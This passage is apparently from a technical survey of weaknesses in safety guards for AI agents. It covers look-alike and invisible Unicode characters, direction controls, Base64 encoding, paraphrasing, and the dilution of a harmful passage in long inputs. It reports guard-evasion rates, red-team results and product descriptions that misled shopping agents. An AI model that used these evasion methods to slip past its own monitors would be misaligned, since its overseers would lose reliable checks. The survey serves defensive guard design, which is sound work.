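Where no such list exists, a program can use the mixed-script detection in UTS #39. It looks up the set of scripts in which each character occurs and intersects these sets. If the intersection is empty, no single script contains the whole string. The word "Circle" with one Cyrillic letter fails this test. Ordinary Japanese passes because the rules treat its several scripts as one writing system.

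The Unicode Consortium documents gaps in the mixed-script test. A string made entirely of Cyrillic letters passes, even if it looks like the English word "scope". A word written in mathematical letters also passes, because Unicode does not assign those letters to a particular script. NFKC converts them to ordinary letters, so the two methods complement each other. The test also flags some legitimate names that mix scripts, such as "Toys-Я-Us".

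### Resemblance and identity

A tool may treat two strings as different even when they look alike, so a guard that treats them as the same can approve the wrong action. Suppose a policy lets an agent send messages to the account `anna`, and another account has the same name but with a Cyrillic "а". A database treats these as two accounts. If the guard replaces look-alikes with Latin letters before checking the name, it mistakes the second account for `anna` and approves the message. The messaging tool then uses the original name and sends the message to the second account.

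In the notation of the safety condition, the guard has read c(x), where c is the cleaning step, while the tool has acted on x. For an allowlist, a guard should therefore compare names exactly as the tool does and use look-alike checks only to flag suspicious names. For a denylist, merging look-alikes may instead block a harmless name. A person or a language model may read the two names as one, so when either is the receiver, it is useful for the guard to check a cleaned copy as well as the original text.

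The same reasoning applies to case folding, which converts capital and small letters to a common form. It is appropriate when the tool ignores case, as in the earlier example of `Notes.txt`, and wrong for a password. The 2025 edition of UTS #39 included a sentence advising the use of case-folded identifiers to reduce confusion, but the 2026 edition omits it.

### Invisible characters

Unicode includes many characters that a screen does not normally show. They have ordinary uses:

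| Characters | Ordinary use |
|---|---|
| Zero-width space | Marks a possible line break in scripts without spaces between words, such as Khmer |
| Zero-width joiner and non-joiner | Control how neighbouring letters connect; the joiner also combines several emoji into one |
| Tag characters | Identify the region in some flag emoji, such as Scotland's |
| Variation selectors | Choose a version of the character before them, such as a plain or a coloured emoji |
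| Direction controls | Keep text in order when Arabic or Hebrew appears alongside English |

None of the four Unicode normalization forms deletes invisible characters. A single zero-width space inside a word makes an exact comparison fail, although a reader sees no difference.

Tag characters mirror the ASCII characters, so they can carry text that a model receives but a person does not see. Research has also shown that sequences of variation selectors can be used to attack AI applications, so the Unicode Consortium added a recommendation to version 18.0 that software make non-conformant uses of variation selectors visible.

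Models sometimes produce odd characters unprompted, so these characters alone are not evidence of an attack. Nemecek and colleagues report that in April 2025 the education company Rumi found two OpenAI models leaving narrow no-break spaces in long answers. Some people took these for a hidden watermark, but OpenAI said they were a side effect of training. NFKC turns the narrow no-break space into an ordinary space.

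Invisible direction controls can mislead a person who approves an agent's actions. Software stores characters in reading order and rearranges them for display, because Arabic and Hebrew run from right to left. The controls can make an approval prompt show parts of a command in a different order from the one the tool uses.

The full skeleton procedure therefore first rearranges each string into display order, moves combining marks back after their letters, and swaps brackets for their mirror images where needed. It then carries out the four steps. The result depends on the direction of the surrounding paragraph, since two strings that look identical in left-to-right text can look different in right-to-left text.

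The Unicode Consortium suggests isolating each part of an email address when displaying it, so that one part cannot rearrange another. An approval prompt could do the same for each argument of a tool call, or print direction controls as visible codes.

### The order of steps

A cleaning pipeline should be idempotent, meaning that running it twice on any input gives the same result as running it once. Otherwise, a later component that repeats the cleaning can change text that the guard has already checked, as in Microsoft's double-decoding flaw.

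Individual steps can be idempotent while their combination is not. For example, suppose a pipeline folds case and then applies NFKC. The trademark sign "™" has no lower-case version, so case folding leaves it unchanged, and NFKC then turns it into the capitals "TM". A second run converts those to "tm". Reversing the two steps fixes this example, but case folding can leave some text unnormalized.

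Deleting invisible characters after normalization causes a similar problem. If a zero-width space separates an "e" from its accent, NFC can't join them. Deleting the space then leaves the "e" and the accent side by side, and a second run joins them into "é". Deleting the space first avoids this. A more general safeguard is to repeat the pipeline until the text stops changing, up to a set number of rounds, or to reject any input that a second run would change.

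Look-alike checks need to compute skeletons before folding case, because folding can remove a resemblance. "AI", with a capital "I", and "Al", with a small "l", have the same skeleton. Folding case first turns them into "ai" and "al", which no longer look alike. One project that paultendo describes computes the skeleton first for this reason and folds case afterwards.

NFKC and the confusables file also disagree about 31 characters, according to paultendo. For example, NFKC converts the old-fashioned long "ſ" to "s", its meaning, while the confusables file maps it to "f", which it looks like. The result depends on which step runs first. A guard can avoid the conflict by computing the skeleton from the original text, separately from NFKC, and using it only to compare names.

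Production errors in the Consortium's own confusables data broke idempotence for some characters in versions before 7.0. The 2025 edition guaranteed idempotence for the whole skeleton, but the 2026 edition guarantees it only for the four inner steps, which exclude the rearrangement for display.

### Measured effects of cleaning

The available measurements come from detectors of AI-written text, not from agent guards. These detectors score how likely a document is to be machine-written. Look-alike and invisible characters distort the score because they break words into unfamiliar tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes.

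Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, tested nine detectors on two collections of English documents, RAID and DetectRL. They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged about 1% of ordinary human writing, then applied the same alterations to human and machine texts. Their cleaning procedure deleted zero-width characters, replaced look-alikes using a table, and applied NFKC.

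This restored 97% of the documents with zero-width characters byte for byte. The other 3% differed because NFKC had also changed characters that were in the original. Every detector returned to its normal performance on these documents. One simple detector had flagged 98% of human texts with zero-width characters as machine-written before cleaning, and it flagged 1% afterwards. An evaluation that altered only the machine texts would have missed those false positives and made the detector appear to have improved. Tests of agent guards should likewise include harmless text with unusual characters.

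Look-alikes were harder to repair. Shill and Nandi compared a table of 47 hand-picked replacements with the 1,861 mappings in UTS #39 that lead to ASCII characters:

| | Hand-picked table | Full UTS #39 table |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutions repaired, DetectRL | 61.8% | 98.0% |
| Substitutions repaired, RAID | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| Unaltered documents changed, DetectRL | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| Unaltered documents changed, RAID | 2.8% | 15.3% |
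| Detectors with more false accusations | 0 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

The small table did so well on RAID because Shill and Nandi chose its entries to cover the substitutions used there. Its weaker result on DetectRL better indicates how it would perform against characters the defender did not expect. The full table covers more characters but also changes more harmless text, partly because it was not designed for rewriting. For example, it can turn a look-alike of capital "I" into a lowercase "l".

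The table may not have caused all of the four detectors' extra false accusations. The version with the full table also repaired extra spaces, which suggests that it included a step for them. Adding such a step to the small table raised false accusations in one detector.

Cui, Meng and Tang (2026), in *NormDetect*, used a stricter threshold, set to flag 0.1% of human texts. They measured recall, the share of machine-written texts that a detector catches, for an existing detector called Binoculars:

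| Machine-written texts | Recall before cleaning | Recall after cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.5% | unchanged |
| With look-alikes | 4.2% | 56.3% |
| With zero-width spaces | 2.0% | 62.0% |

The detector flagged seven of 7,521 human documents both with and without cleaning, so cleaning added no false positives. The recall figures are less certain because Cui and colleagues divided 600 machine-written documents into twelve groups, so each figure is based on about 50 texts, and the texts differ between groups. Some of the gap between the recovered recall figures and 75.5% may be due to chance.

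The clearest test of NFKC on its own is in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (Creanga and Dinu, 2026). They replaced letters in machine-written English with look-alikes, and 41% of the texts escaped the one detector they tested. NFKC did not change that figure, but a table of common look-alikes reduced it to 2%.

The result for NFKC should hold for any guard, because it follows from the Unicode tables, not the detector. The recovery rates are much weaker evidence about agent guards, because a detector's score depends on hundreds of words and one wrongly restored letter barely changes it. In a command or an account name, a single wrong letter can change which action the guard approves. All three studies also used English text, where cleaning does the least damage.

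### The cost to other languages, names and code

Deleting all invisible characters changes the meaning of some sentences and the spelling of others. In Persian, the same letters mean "names" without a zero-width non-joiner and "a letter" with one. The Malayalam word for "eyewitness" is misspelled without a non-joiner, and "Sri Lanka" in Sinhala needs a zero-width joiner to display correctly. Deletion also splits a family emoji into separate people and removes the region code from the emoji for Scotland's flag.

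Invisible characters are common in ordinary writing. Nemecek and colleagues studied four of them and found some in the unaltered test sentences of 22 languages.

A guard can instead allow joiners only where they have a function. The Unicode Consortium describes these places with short patterns, such as a non-joiner between two letters that would otherwise connect. Joiners are rare in most text, so the extra check takes little time. The check reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Tamil, for example, needs a joiner in only one case, but the patterns also allow other sequences, most of which look the same without the joiner.

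According to Nemecek and colleagues, the confusables file has sparse data for Chinese, Japanese, Korean and the Indic scripts. Careless cleaning also damages text in some Indic scripts, so their users can end up with both corrupted text and weaker protection from the look-alike check.

Replacing look-alike characters can corrupt names, web addresses and program code in any language. In a Russian surname, it produces a mixture of Cyrillic and Latin letters that no database will match. Cui and colleagues note that their table rewrites characters in all three kinds of text. When they protected addresses, code and numbers from cleaning, none of their detector's results changed, but they measured detection, not whether the code still ran.

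### Rewriting, rejecting and flagging

A guard that finds unusual characters can rewrite the text, reject it or flag it for a closer look. The best choice depends on what the text is for.

Rewriting suits text whose exact characters do not matter, such as an English search query. The tool has to receive the rewritten text, as with Akhavani and colleagues' repair tool for web forms, so that the guard checks the same text the tool uses. NFC is usually safe for rewriting, but NFKC and look-alike tables change too much for documents, code or anything else that someone will want back unaltered. Logging the original at least makes it possible to trace a damaged name.

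Rejection suits short strings with a known format, such as tool names, account names and option values. The rules for these strings can be strict without affecting ordinary writing. For example, Unicode's default profile for identifiers has listed joiners as restricted since version 15.0, but documents can still use them. If the model produced the odd character by accident, an error message with the character's code point lets the model try again. People whose real names break the rules need another option. For name registration, the Unicode Consortium suggests a "soft no", a refusal that the applicant can appeal with more information.

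Flagging does the least damage to long text in many languages. The guard leaves the text unchanged, checks both the original and a cleaned copy, and compares the results. Shill and Nandi describe an earlier detector by Sai Teja and colleagues that passes the difference between the original and cleaned text to a classifier as a warning sign.

Flagging every difference would produce too many alarms. With the full UTS #39 table, about one in seven unaltered RAID documents would have triggered an alarm, and all of those were in English. A more useful rule is to escalate when the guard would allow one version and block the other, or when a name matches the skeleton of a known contact without being the same name. The reviewer then needs to see the code points, because the two versions may look identical on screen.

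## Text classifiers that read differently from the model they protect

Many guards are trained classifiers, small models that estimate how likely a text is to contain a prompt injection or a harmful request. Developers cannot easily predict how much an altered character will change this estimate. Its effect on a rule matcher is easier to work out because the matcher compares characters directly. A classifier guard fails when the alteration lowers its score but the receiver, usually the agent's own language model, can still interpret the text.

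### From text to verdict

Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026), in *Reflex-Guard*, describe a compact classifier guard. The simplest of its seven versions works like this:

1. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words, and looks up each one in a fixed vocabulary.
2. A small language model turns each token into a list of 384 numbers that also reflects the surrounding tokens.
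3. The guard averages these lists and scales the result to a standard length. The outcome, x, represents the whole text.
4. A classifier multiplies each number in x by a learned weight w and adds everything up with a constant b, which gives the score z = w·x + b.
5. The formula p = 1/(1 + e^−z) converts the score into a probability of harm between 0 and 1.
6. The guard blocks the text if p reaches a threshold, by default 0.25.

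Near the threshold, a small shift in the score reverses the guard's decision. A score of −1.0 gives a probability of 0.27, and the guard blocks the text, but a score of −1.2 gives 0.23, and the guard allows it.

Suppose the vocabulary contains `calendar` as a single token. If a Cyrillic "а" replaces the first Latin "a", the tokenizer no longer finds the word and may split it into `c`, `а`, `lend` and `ar`. The classifier then receives four tokens that have little to do with dates. A zero-width space inside the word can have the same effect.

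*DeBERTa-ConPara* (Mady, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the tokenizers of three widely used classifier models all broke altered words into fragments instead of marking them as unknown. This is worse for a guard because a guard could count "unknown" markers as a warning sign, but fragments also occur in ordinary rare words and names. The fragments also fill the classifier's limited input sooner.

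Changing a few characters can affect a classifier's result. The detector that Creanga and Dinu tested missed 13% of machine-written texts when they replaced about 14 characters in each, and the share stopped rising at about 60 characters. One broken word probably matters more in a short message, because the classifier has fewer tokens to average.

### Why the model may still understand

The protected model's tokenizer probably splits the altered word into pieces too, but the model is much better at recovering the meaning. The language model inside Ahmed and colleagues' guard has 33 million parameters, and they compare it with models of 7 to 70 billion. A large model has usually been trained on many misspelled, encoded and mixed-script texts, and it can use the rest of the sentence to work out a damaged word. In "Put the dentist in my c-lendar for Tuesday", the other words leave little doubt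 that "c-lendar" means "calendar". The model can also work through a passage over several steps, while the classifier computes one score in one pass.

Testers can tell a misreading from a coverage gap by giving the classifier the plain version of the altered text. If it blocks the plain version but allows the altered one, the alteration caused a misreading. If it allows both, its training did not cover the case, and cleaning the text won't help.

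More capable models can make the mismatch worse. Schwarz tested four models in 2025 and found that those better at reconstructing disguised requests could also be more likely to produce usable output from them if no guard intervened at that stage. The pattern had exceptions, and the tests covered only text output, with no tools connected.

Even large models perform worse on disguised text. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of a benchmark of difficult science questions in plain form, but only 49% and 32.3% under two schemes that broke up the questions and disguised the answers. A guard's failure to read disguised text matters less when the model can barely use that text either. However, the large difference between the two schemes suggests that some disguises impair the model much less than others, so a defender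 can't rely on the model struggling too.

In *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) tested six guardrails on altered prompts and found average evasion rates from about 20% to over 90%, depending on the guardrail and the type of prompt. These figures are out of date because they describe products available by early 2025. One product's average evasion rate for prompt injections had already dropped from 77% to 20% between its first and second versions.

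Shill and Nandi argue that when a detector of AI-written text does badly on altered characters, the result mostly reflects a failure to clean the text first and reveals little about the detector itself. The same is probably true of guards, at least for alterations that cleaning can reverse.

### Cleaning the text for both readers

The most direct fix is to clean the text once and give that copy to both the guard and the model. They may still interpret the same characters differently.

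*enclawed* (Metere, 2026) does part of this in a gateway that connects a personal AI assistant to chat services and tools. Before untrusted text enters the model's prompt, the gateway replaces control characters with a visible symbol, then deletes direction controls and zero-width characters. It then labels any line that imitates the start of a system or user message. Finally, it puts a zero-width character in front of any line that could close a quoted block of code, so the text after it stays inside the quotation.

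These steps make hidden characters harmless or visible, but they don't replace look-alike letters or decode anything, so the misspelled `calendar` would pass through unchanged. The last step is also fragile because it relies on zero-width characters, which an earlier step deletes. If a later component strips them again, the quoted block can close early. Anyone combining several cleaners has to check what each one adds as well as what it removes.

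If the agent has to return a document intact, the guard can clean only its own copy and leave the original for the model.

### Decoding before classification

Unicode normalization has no effect on text encoded in ordinary letters and digits. Base64, which email programs use for attachments, represents any data with 64 common characters and some padding. The word "room" becomes `cm9vbQ==`. Many language models can read this directly.

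Ahmed and colleagues report that their classifier cannot reliably detect prompts that are still encoded, because the numbers it uses for them are similar to those for harmless prompts. Their guard therefore searches for encoded passages, decodes them and adds the label "DECODED" before computing a score. With this step, it caught every Base64 prompt in their test at the default threshold. The search and decoding took less than a tenth of a millisecond.

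Recognizing an encoded passage is harder than decoding it. The published formula matches any four consecutive characters that Base64 permits, so if applied literally it would flag the plain word "room", which decodes to three meaningless bytes. A practical guard needs stricter conditions, such as a minimum length and readable output. It should also keep the original text alongside the decoded version, so that it still checks any plain text it decodes by mistake.

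Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, studied shopping agents that use AP2, a protocol for payments by AI agents. One part of their defence is a scanner that checks merchants' product descriptions for instructions to the agent. They published a list of what the scanner handles without a separate decoding step:

| Form of the text | Caught? | Proposed repair |
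|---|---|---|
| Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes, zero-width characters, full-width letters | Yes | |
| HTML character codes, HTML comments, code blocks | Yes | |
| Prose in Spanish, French, German, Italian, Portuguese and Hebrew | Yes | |
| Identifiers split across several fields | Partly | Put the pieces together before scanning |
| Base64 | No | Decode first |
| Web-address encoding | No | Decode first |
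| Several encodings on top of one another | Not tested | Decode repeatedly and scan every level |

The list gives no detection rates, so a "yes" does not show how reliably the scanner catches that form. Anyone who deploys the scanner can still use the list to see which decoders to add. Repeated decoding needs a limit on the number of rounds, or the guard could spend a long time processing a single message.

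A scanner that covers many forms can also block legitimate text. Louck and colleagues' scanner blocked none of 1,000 ordinary shopping carts, but it raised false alarms on 6 of 50 (12%) deliberately varied harmless texts. With so few texts, the true rate for such material could be from about 6% to 24%. The errors clustered in Hebrew policy text, programming examples and step-by-step tutorials.

No set of decoders can cover a code defined during the conversation. If a user writes "from now on, apple means Tuesday", the reply "see you on apple" makes sense only to a reader who has seen the earlier message. Anthropic's previous safeguard for Claude had this weakness because one classifier checked prompts and another checked replies in isolation. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier" that evaluates each reply together with the preceding conversation.

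Paid testers then looked for ways past both systems. They found 13 serious weaknesses in about 695,000 attempts on the old system and 2 in about 226,000 on the new one, roughly half the rate per attempt. Two cases are too few for a precise comparison, and the systems protected different Claude models. The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run.

### Training on altered text

A developer can also train a classifier on altered examples to teach it to recognize them. Mady and colleagues found that cleaning the training data can undo this benefit without anyone noticing. They studied detectors of AI-written text using the RAID collection, which contains each document in its original form and several altered forms.

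Three of the alterations only substitute or insert characters, so normalization turns the altered copies back into the originals. The usual deduplication then deletes these copies, so the classifier is never trained on the altered characters it was supposed to learn about. In a sample of 1,892 texts, only 1,223 remained, a loss of 35.4%.

To separate the effects, Mady and colleagues normalized the text in training, in use, in both or in neither. The table shows the share of machine-written texts each version caught when it wrongly flagged 1% of human ones:

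| | Raw text in use | Normalized text in use |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on normalized text | 79.5% | 94.5% |
| Trained on raw text | 93.8% | 96.6% |

A classifier trained on clean text but used on raw text performed worst, catching 11% of the texts with look-alike characters and 1% of those with zero-width spaces. Training on raw text raised these figures to 86% and 74%. Training on raw text and also normalizing the input in use raised both to 97%, the same as for unaltered text.

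The best result in the table is less certain than it looks. When the detector normalized text in use, raw training added only about two points. Each figure comes from a single training run, and three runs of one configuration varied by more than ten points when only the random starting point changed. The large penalty for mismatched training and use is much better supported. Raw training is still a sensible precaution for a guard, because it gives the classifier some training on altered characters that the cleaner might miss.

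Training on about six times as many altered examples raised the result on RAID by half a point but lowered it by 3.4 points on another collection. These figures apply to English documents and may not carry over to guards. But any classifier would lose training examples if its developers normalized and deduplicated altered text.

Mady and colleagues also remove accents and other combining marks when they clean the text, so "résumé" becomes "resume". This is acceptable only if the classifier alone reads the cleaned copy.

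### Scoring the original and the cleaned copy

Checking both the original and a cleaned copy also works with a classifier. The guard scores each version and blocks the input if either score reaches the threshold. The cleaned copy restores broken words, and the original keeps evidence that cleaning erases, such as a long run of invisible characters.

Louck and colleagues' scanner runs several checks and adopts the most severe verdict, ranked from allow to flag to block. They prove that adding a check can therefore never turn a block into an approval. They did not test the pairing of raw and cleaned text, but the same argument applies, so checking both catches everything that either check would catch alone.

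Running the classifier twice can also increase false alarms. If each check wrongly blocks 1% of harmless texts, the two together may block up to 2%. Raising the thresholds to bring the rate back to 1% can let through some harmful texts that a single check used to catch. The second run adds little time if the classifier is small. Ahmed and colleagues' guard takes about 38 milliseconds per prompt.

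### Classifiers that use the model's own activations

Cleaning, decoding and training are all meant to bring the guard's reading closer to the model's. Another approach is to use the model's own reading as the guard's input. Each layer of a language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of these numbers, much like the scoring step in Ahmed and colleagues' guard. If the model processes the damaged word as "calendar", its activations may reflect that, and the probe needs no decoder or table of look-alikes.

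Anthropic tested such a system on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues describe a probe that scores every exchange while the model writes its reply. In training, they averaged the probe's score over 16 tokens so that one odd token would not trigger an alarm. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier also reads the exchange, and the final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45.

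In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Testers made about 198,000 attempts to get past the system over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak (a single method that works on all eight target questions).

The probe needs little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* puts the extra computation for the whole system at about 1%.

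Anthropic earlier tested classifiers that reuse a model's internal computations. The best version slightly outperformed a separate classifier that added about 25% to computing costs, but Anthropic warned against relying on that result until testers had tried to defeat the classifier. In the 2026 trials, testers tried to defeat the newer system.

These trials do not show that a probe reads altered characters as the model does, because they measured the testers' overall success and did not isolate that kind of change. The best indirect evidence is that, on a set of past jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores agreed less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. The probe therefore seems to use information that separate classifiers lack, which may or may not include the meaning of words with altered characters.

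A probe also recognizes only what its developers trained it to recognize. Anthropic's probe detects help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so catching an instruction to empty someone's calendar would require a different probe. Only whoever runs the model can access its activations, so a company that rents a model over the internet usually has to rely on the provider's probe or on a classifier that reads text.

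### Rephrasing in plain characters

A competition at the 2024 SaTML conference shows the limits of normalization. According to *Prompt Injection Attacks in Defended Systems* (2024), defenders wrote instructions and filters to make a language model keep a secret. Attackers then tried to extract the secret by talking to the model, while the defences stayed fixed.

Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, sorts the successful approaches into four classes and proposes a repair for each:

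| What the attacker changed | Repair |
|---|---|
| Laid out the request as program code | Convert the formatting to a canonical form before filtering |
| Used numeric codes for characters | Decode the numbers |
| Split words into pieces | Join the pieces |
| Presented the request in a misleading context | Keep system instructions strictly separate from user text |

Maloyan concludes that normalization neutralizes the first three classes. This follows from how the methods work, but the thesis does not measure the effect of normalization separately. A defence with three layers (system instructions, a text filter and a second language model) reduced the attack success rate from about 90% to between 15% and 25%, and no combination of filters stopped all four classes. In Maloyan's examples of numeric codes and split words, the altered text was in the model's reply, so a guard on the output needs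 the same decoding as a guard on the input.

The misleading context is a different problem, because the characters are ordinary and the guard may read them correctly. Suppose an agent must not reveal its user's home address. "What is her address?" and "Where should the courier go if she's at home?" both ask for it. A canonical form would have to turn every such question into the same sentence, and no standard defines when two sentences mean the same thing.

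In Mady and colleagues' study, normalization helped with only two of RAID's twelve kinds of alteration, and paraphrasing was not one of them. Ahmed and colleagues' guard missed many harmful requests restructured in ordinary language. Detecting them well required lowering its threshold from 0.25 to 0.03, which also blocks more harmless prompts.

Text can mislead an agent without containing an instruction. Louck and colleagues tested product descriptions that falsely presented a cheaper item as discontinued and a more expensive one as its replacement. Seventeen Google models recommended the more expensive item in 23% to 73% of trials, compared with 1.2% for Claude Opus 5. A filter can't catch these descriptions by looking for odd characters or commands, because they contain neither. Louck and colleagues instead have the agent ask the user before it chooses the more expensive of two matching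 products, unless the user has already set a budget.

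## Inputs too long for the guard to check in full

A guard that checks only the beginning of a long input can miss a harmful instruction later on, even if it decodes every character correctly. Suppose an agent receives a 10,000-token rental contract with an instruction near the end to cancel the user's other bookings. A guard that examines only the first 4,096 tokens checks 41% of the contract and misses the instruction, but the agent reads the whole contract and may follow it.

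### Why guards read less than the model

A language model's context window is the amount of text it can process at once. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic has added to its coding agent, has a window of one million tokens (Anthropic, 2026). *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on an open guard classifier from Astroware AI, puts the window of most guard models at 1,024 or 2,048 tokens. The larger of these is about 0.2% of Claude Fable 5.2's window.

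Most of the difference comes from time and money. A guard runs on every request, and the user waits until it finishes, so developers keep it small. The smaller version of Astroware's guard has 0.8 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on inputs of up to 1,200 tokens, so it has no training on longer inputs even if it can accept them. Rule-based guards have no context window, but they still need size limits, because a huge command or web request could otherwise occupy the parser for a long time.

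Agents make this problem worse because they add every file, web page and tool result to the conversation. A guard that reads the whole conversation eventually exceeds its input limit, even if each message is short.

### Truncation, chunks and overlapping windows

The least compute-intensive way to handle a long input is to truncate it to the length the guard accepts. This discards the most recent text if the start is kept, or the earlier context if the end is kept, so the guard approves inputs that include text it hasn't checked.

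A guard can instead split the input into chunks, check each one and block the input if any chunk looks unsafe. The guard then reads every token, but a boundary can fall in the middle of a sentence. One chunk might end with "cancel the other bookings" and the next begin with "only if Anna agrees", so neither contains the whole instruction.

Overlapping windows reduce this problem. Each window covers W tokens and starts S tokens after the previous one, where S is called the stride. The first window covers W tokens of an input of length L, and every later window adds up to S new ones, so when L is greater than W the number of passes is

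**n = ⌈(L − W) / S⌉ + 1**

where the brackets mean rounding up. For the rental contract, with W = 4,096 and S = 2,048, the fraction is 5,904 / 2,048, or about 2.9. This rounds up to 3, so the guard needs 4 passes. Any passage no longer than the overlap, W − S, fits completely inside at least one window.

| Method, with W = 4,096 | Passes for 10,000 tokens | What the guard misses |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | 1 | 5,904 tokens |
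| Separate chunks | 3 | The connection between text on either side of a boundary |
| Overlapping windows, S = 2,048 | 4 | Connections between distant parts of the text |

Astroware's guard splits long inputs into overlapping windows and flags the whole input if it finds any window unsafe. Operators can change the stride after deployment without retraining the model. The developers considered summarizing long inputs first, but a summarizer can drop details that matter to the safety check.

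The amount of computation depends heavily on the window size. With 1,024-token windows and a stride of 512, which is closer to the input lengths used to train the guard, checking the contract takes 19 passes. A system with spare processors can run them at the same time, which shortens the wait but saves no computation. *HaloGuard 1.0* therefore recommends the method mainly for monitoring after the fact. This is a serious limitation for an agent, because an alarm raised after the tool has run can't prevent the cancellation. The report also gives no detection rates for the windowed version.

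*Prompt Overflow* (2026) points out that windowing relies on at least one window containing strong enough evidence by itself, so a guard can still miss evidence spread thinly across several windows.

### Long texts that fit in the guard's window

A larger window lets the guard process the whole text, but doesn't ensure that it will detect a short unsafe passage. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) measured how often guards miss such passages. They took short passages labelled safe or unsafe from 17 existing benchmarks and placed each one in neutral text from English Wikipedia. They first removed any Wikipedia excerpt that at least one of a group of guards flagged when it was checked alone. The combined texts ranged from 256 to 32,768 words, with the passage at the start, at the end or at one of three points between. The main test had 30,400 texts.

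The results cover 15 guardrails, counting two of the 13 models twice because they have both a strict and a lenient setting. Across the 13 models, using the strict setting for those two, average recall on unsafe passages fell from 76.0% at 256 words to 25.1% at 32,768. Accuracy on safe passages rose by only 1.3 percentage points on average across all 15 entries. So for most of the guards, longer texts shifted the verdict towards "safe".

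The averages hide large differences between guards. This selection shows the share of unsafe passages that each one caught:

| Guard | 256 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard 20B | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% |
| PolyGuard 7B | 91.9% | 87.0% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B, strict | 87.9% | 80.0% | 33.5% |
| LlamaGuard3 8B | 66.1% | 25.9% | 14.5% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 41.5% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
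| WildGuard 7B | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% |

A guard's score on short texts is a poor predictor of its performance on long ones. WildGuard slightly outperformed GPT-OSS-SafeGuard at 256 words but caught almost no unsafe passages at 32,768. Part of this drop came from formatting, since about 40% of its outputs at the greatest length couldn't be read as verdicts and the scoring counted these as wrong. A system that blocks whenever it can't read the verdict would catch some of the unsafe passages WildGuard missed, but it would also block many safe texts.

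Adding neutral text makes the input longer and the unsafe passage a smaller share of it. To separate these effects, Chen and colleagues built a control in which copies of the unsafe passage filled the whole text. Recall then fell only from 85.4% to 67.5%, a drop of 18 points compared with 51 in the main test, which suggests that dilution is the main cause. The control may understate the effect of length, though, since repetition gives a guard many chances to detect the passage.

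Another experiment supports the dilution explanation without relying on repetition. It tested six guards on texts of roughly 8,000 words or more. Hiding everything except the unsafe passage raised recall from 47.8% to 70.2%, while showing the guards an equal amount of random neutral text instead lowered it to 24.0%. Shortening the input helped only if it kept the unsafe passage, which is a good argument against truncation.

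Chen and colleagues also looked for the cause inside those six guards. When a language model computes its next output, it gives every earlier token an attention weight, and the weights add up to 1. The researchers measured these weights at the point where each guard produces its verdict. Between the shortest and longest texts, the unsafe passage's share of attention fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1, as the neutral text took up more of the total. The guards' scores for "unsafe" also fell relative to their scores for "safe". In the control, attention to the passage rose and the scores did not generally fall.

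These measurements suggest that diluted attention may weaken the guard's score and cause it to miss the unsafe passage, but correlation alone can't establish this. A more direct test changed the weights in some of the model's attention heads, the components within each layer that compute their own sets of weights. Multiplying the weight on the unsafe passage by eight in a small group of relevant heads raised recall by 6.4 points, while the same change in randomly chosen heads slightly lowered it. Hiding the surrounding text had raised recall by more than 22 points, so diluted attention in those heads probably accounts for only part of the loss.

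Recall for the six guards also fell with other kinds of neutral text, by 41 points in real chat conversations, 35 in program code and 33 in Chinese text. This is relevant to agents, which read a lot of chat and code, but the benchmark consists of artificially assembled texts. Its labels cover harmful requests and replies, so recall may fall by more or less for a guard that checks tool calls or looks for prompt injections.

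### Gains and false alarms from smaller pieces

If dilution is the main problem, checking a text in chunks should help, because an unsafe passage makes up a larger share of a short chunk than of a long document. Chen and colleagues split texts into separate chunks of 64 to 512 words and flagged a text if the guard flagged any of its chunks.

They also tried sharpening the attention of selected heads, which leaves the text whole. A head normally computes a raw score s for each token and gives the token a weight proportional to e^s. Sharpening first divides every score by a number τ below 1, which increases the weight of higher-scoring tokens relative to lower-scoring ones. If two tokens have raw scores of 2 and 1, the ratio of their weights is normally e, or about 2.7. With τ = 0.5, it becomes e², or about 7.4.

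The best settings varied with text length, so for each guard they chose settings by length and by whether the text was a prompt or a reply. Any text that the ordinary single pass flagged stayed flagged. Averaged over six guards and five test sets, chunking raised detection scores by 22 points, and sharpening raised them by 13. The scores were recall on two sets and F1 on the other three. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged texts that are really unsafe. Weak guards gained the most. Chunking added 40 points for NemotronGuardV3 and nothing for PolyGuard, which already handled long texts well.

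At 32,768 words, chunking processed 2.9 times as many tokens as a single pass, and sharpening processed 1.8 times as many. Sharpening requires access to the model's internals, so it works only for guards with published weights. Chunking also works for closed guards, because anyone can split a text before sending it.

The larger drawback of chunking is false alarms, which add up across windows as they do when a guard scores two copies of a text. If each window of a safe document triggers a false alarm with probability f, independently of the others, then n windows trigger at least one with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. The smaller model in *HaloGuard 1.0* wrongly flagged 4.3% of safe prompts on seven benchmarks. At that rate, a document with 4 windows would trigger an alarm 16% of the time and one with 19 windows 57% of the time. The true figures are probably lower, because windows from one document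 resemble each other and their false alarms tend to cluster.

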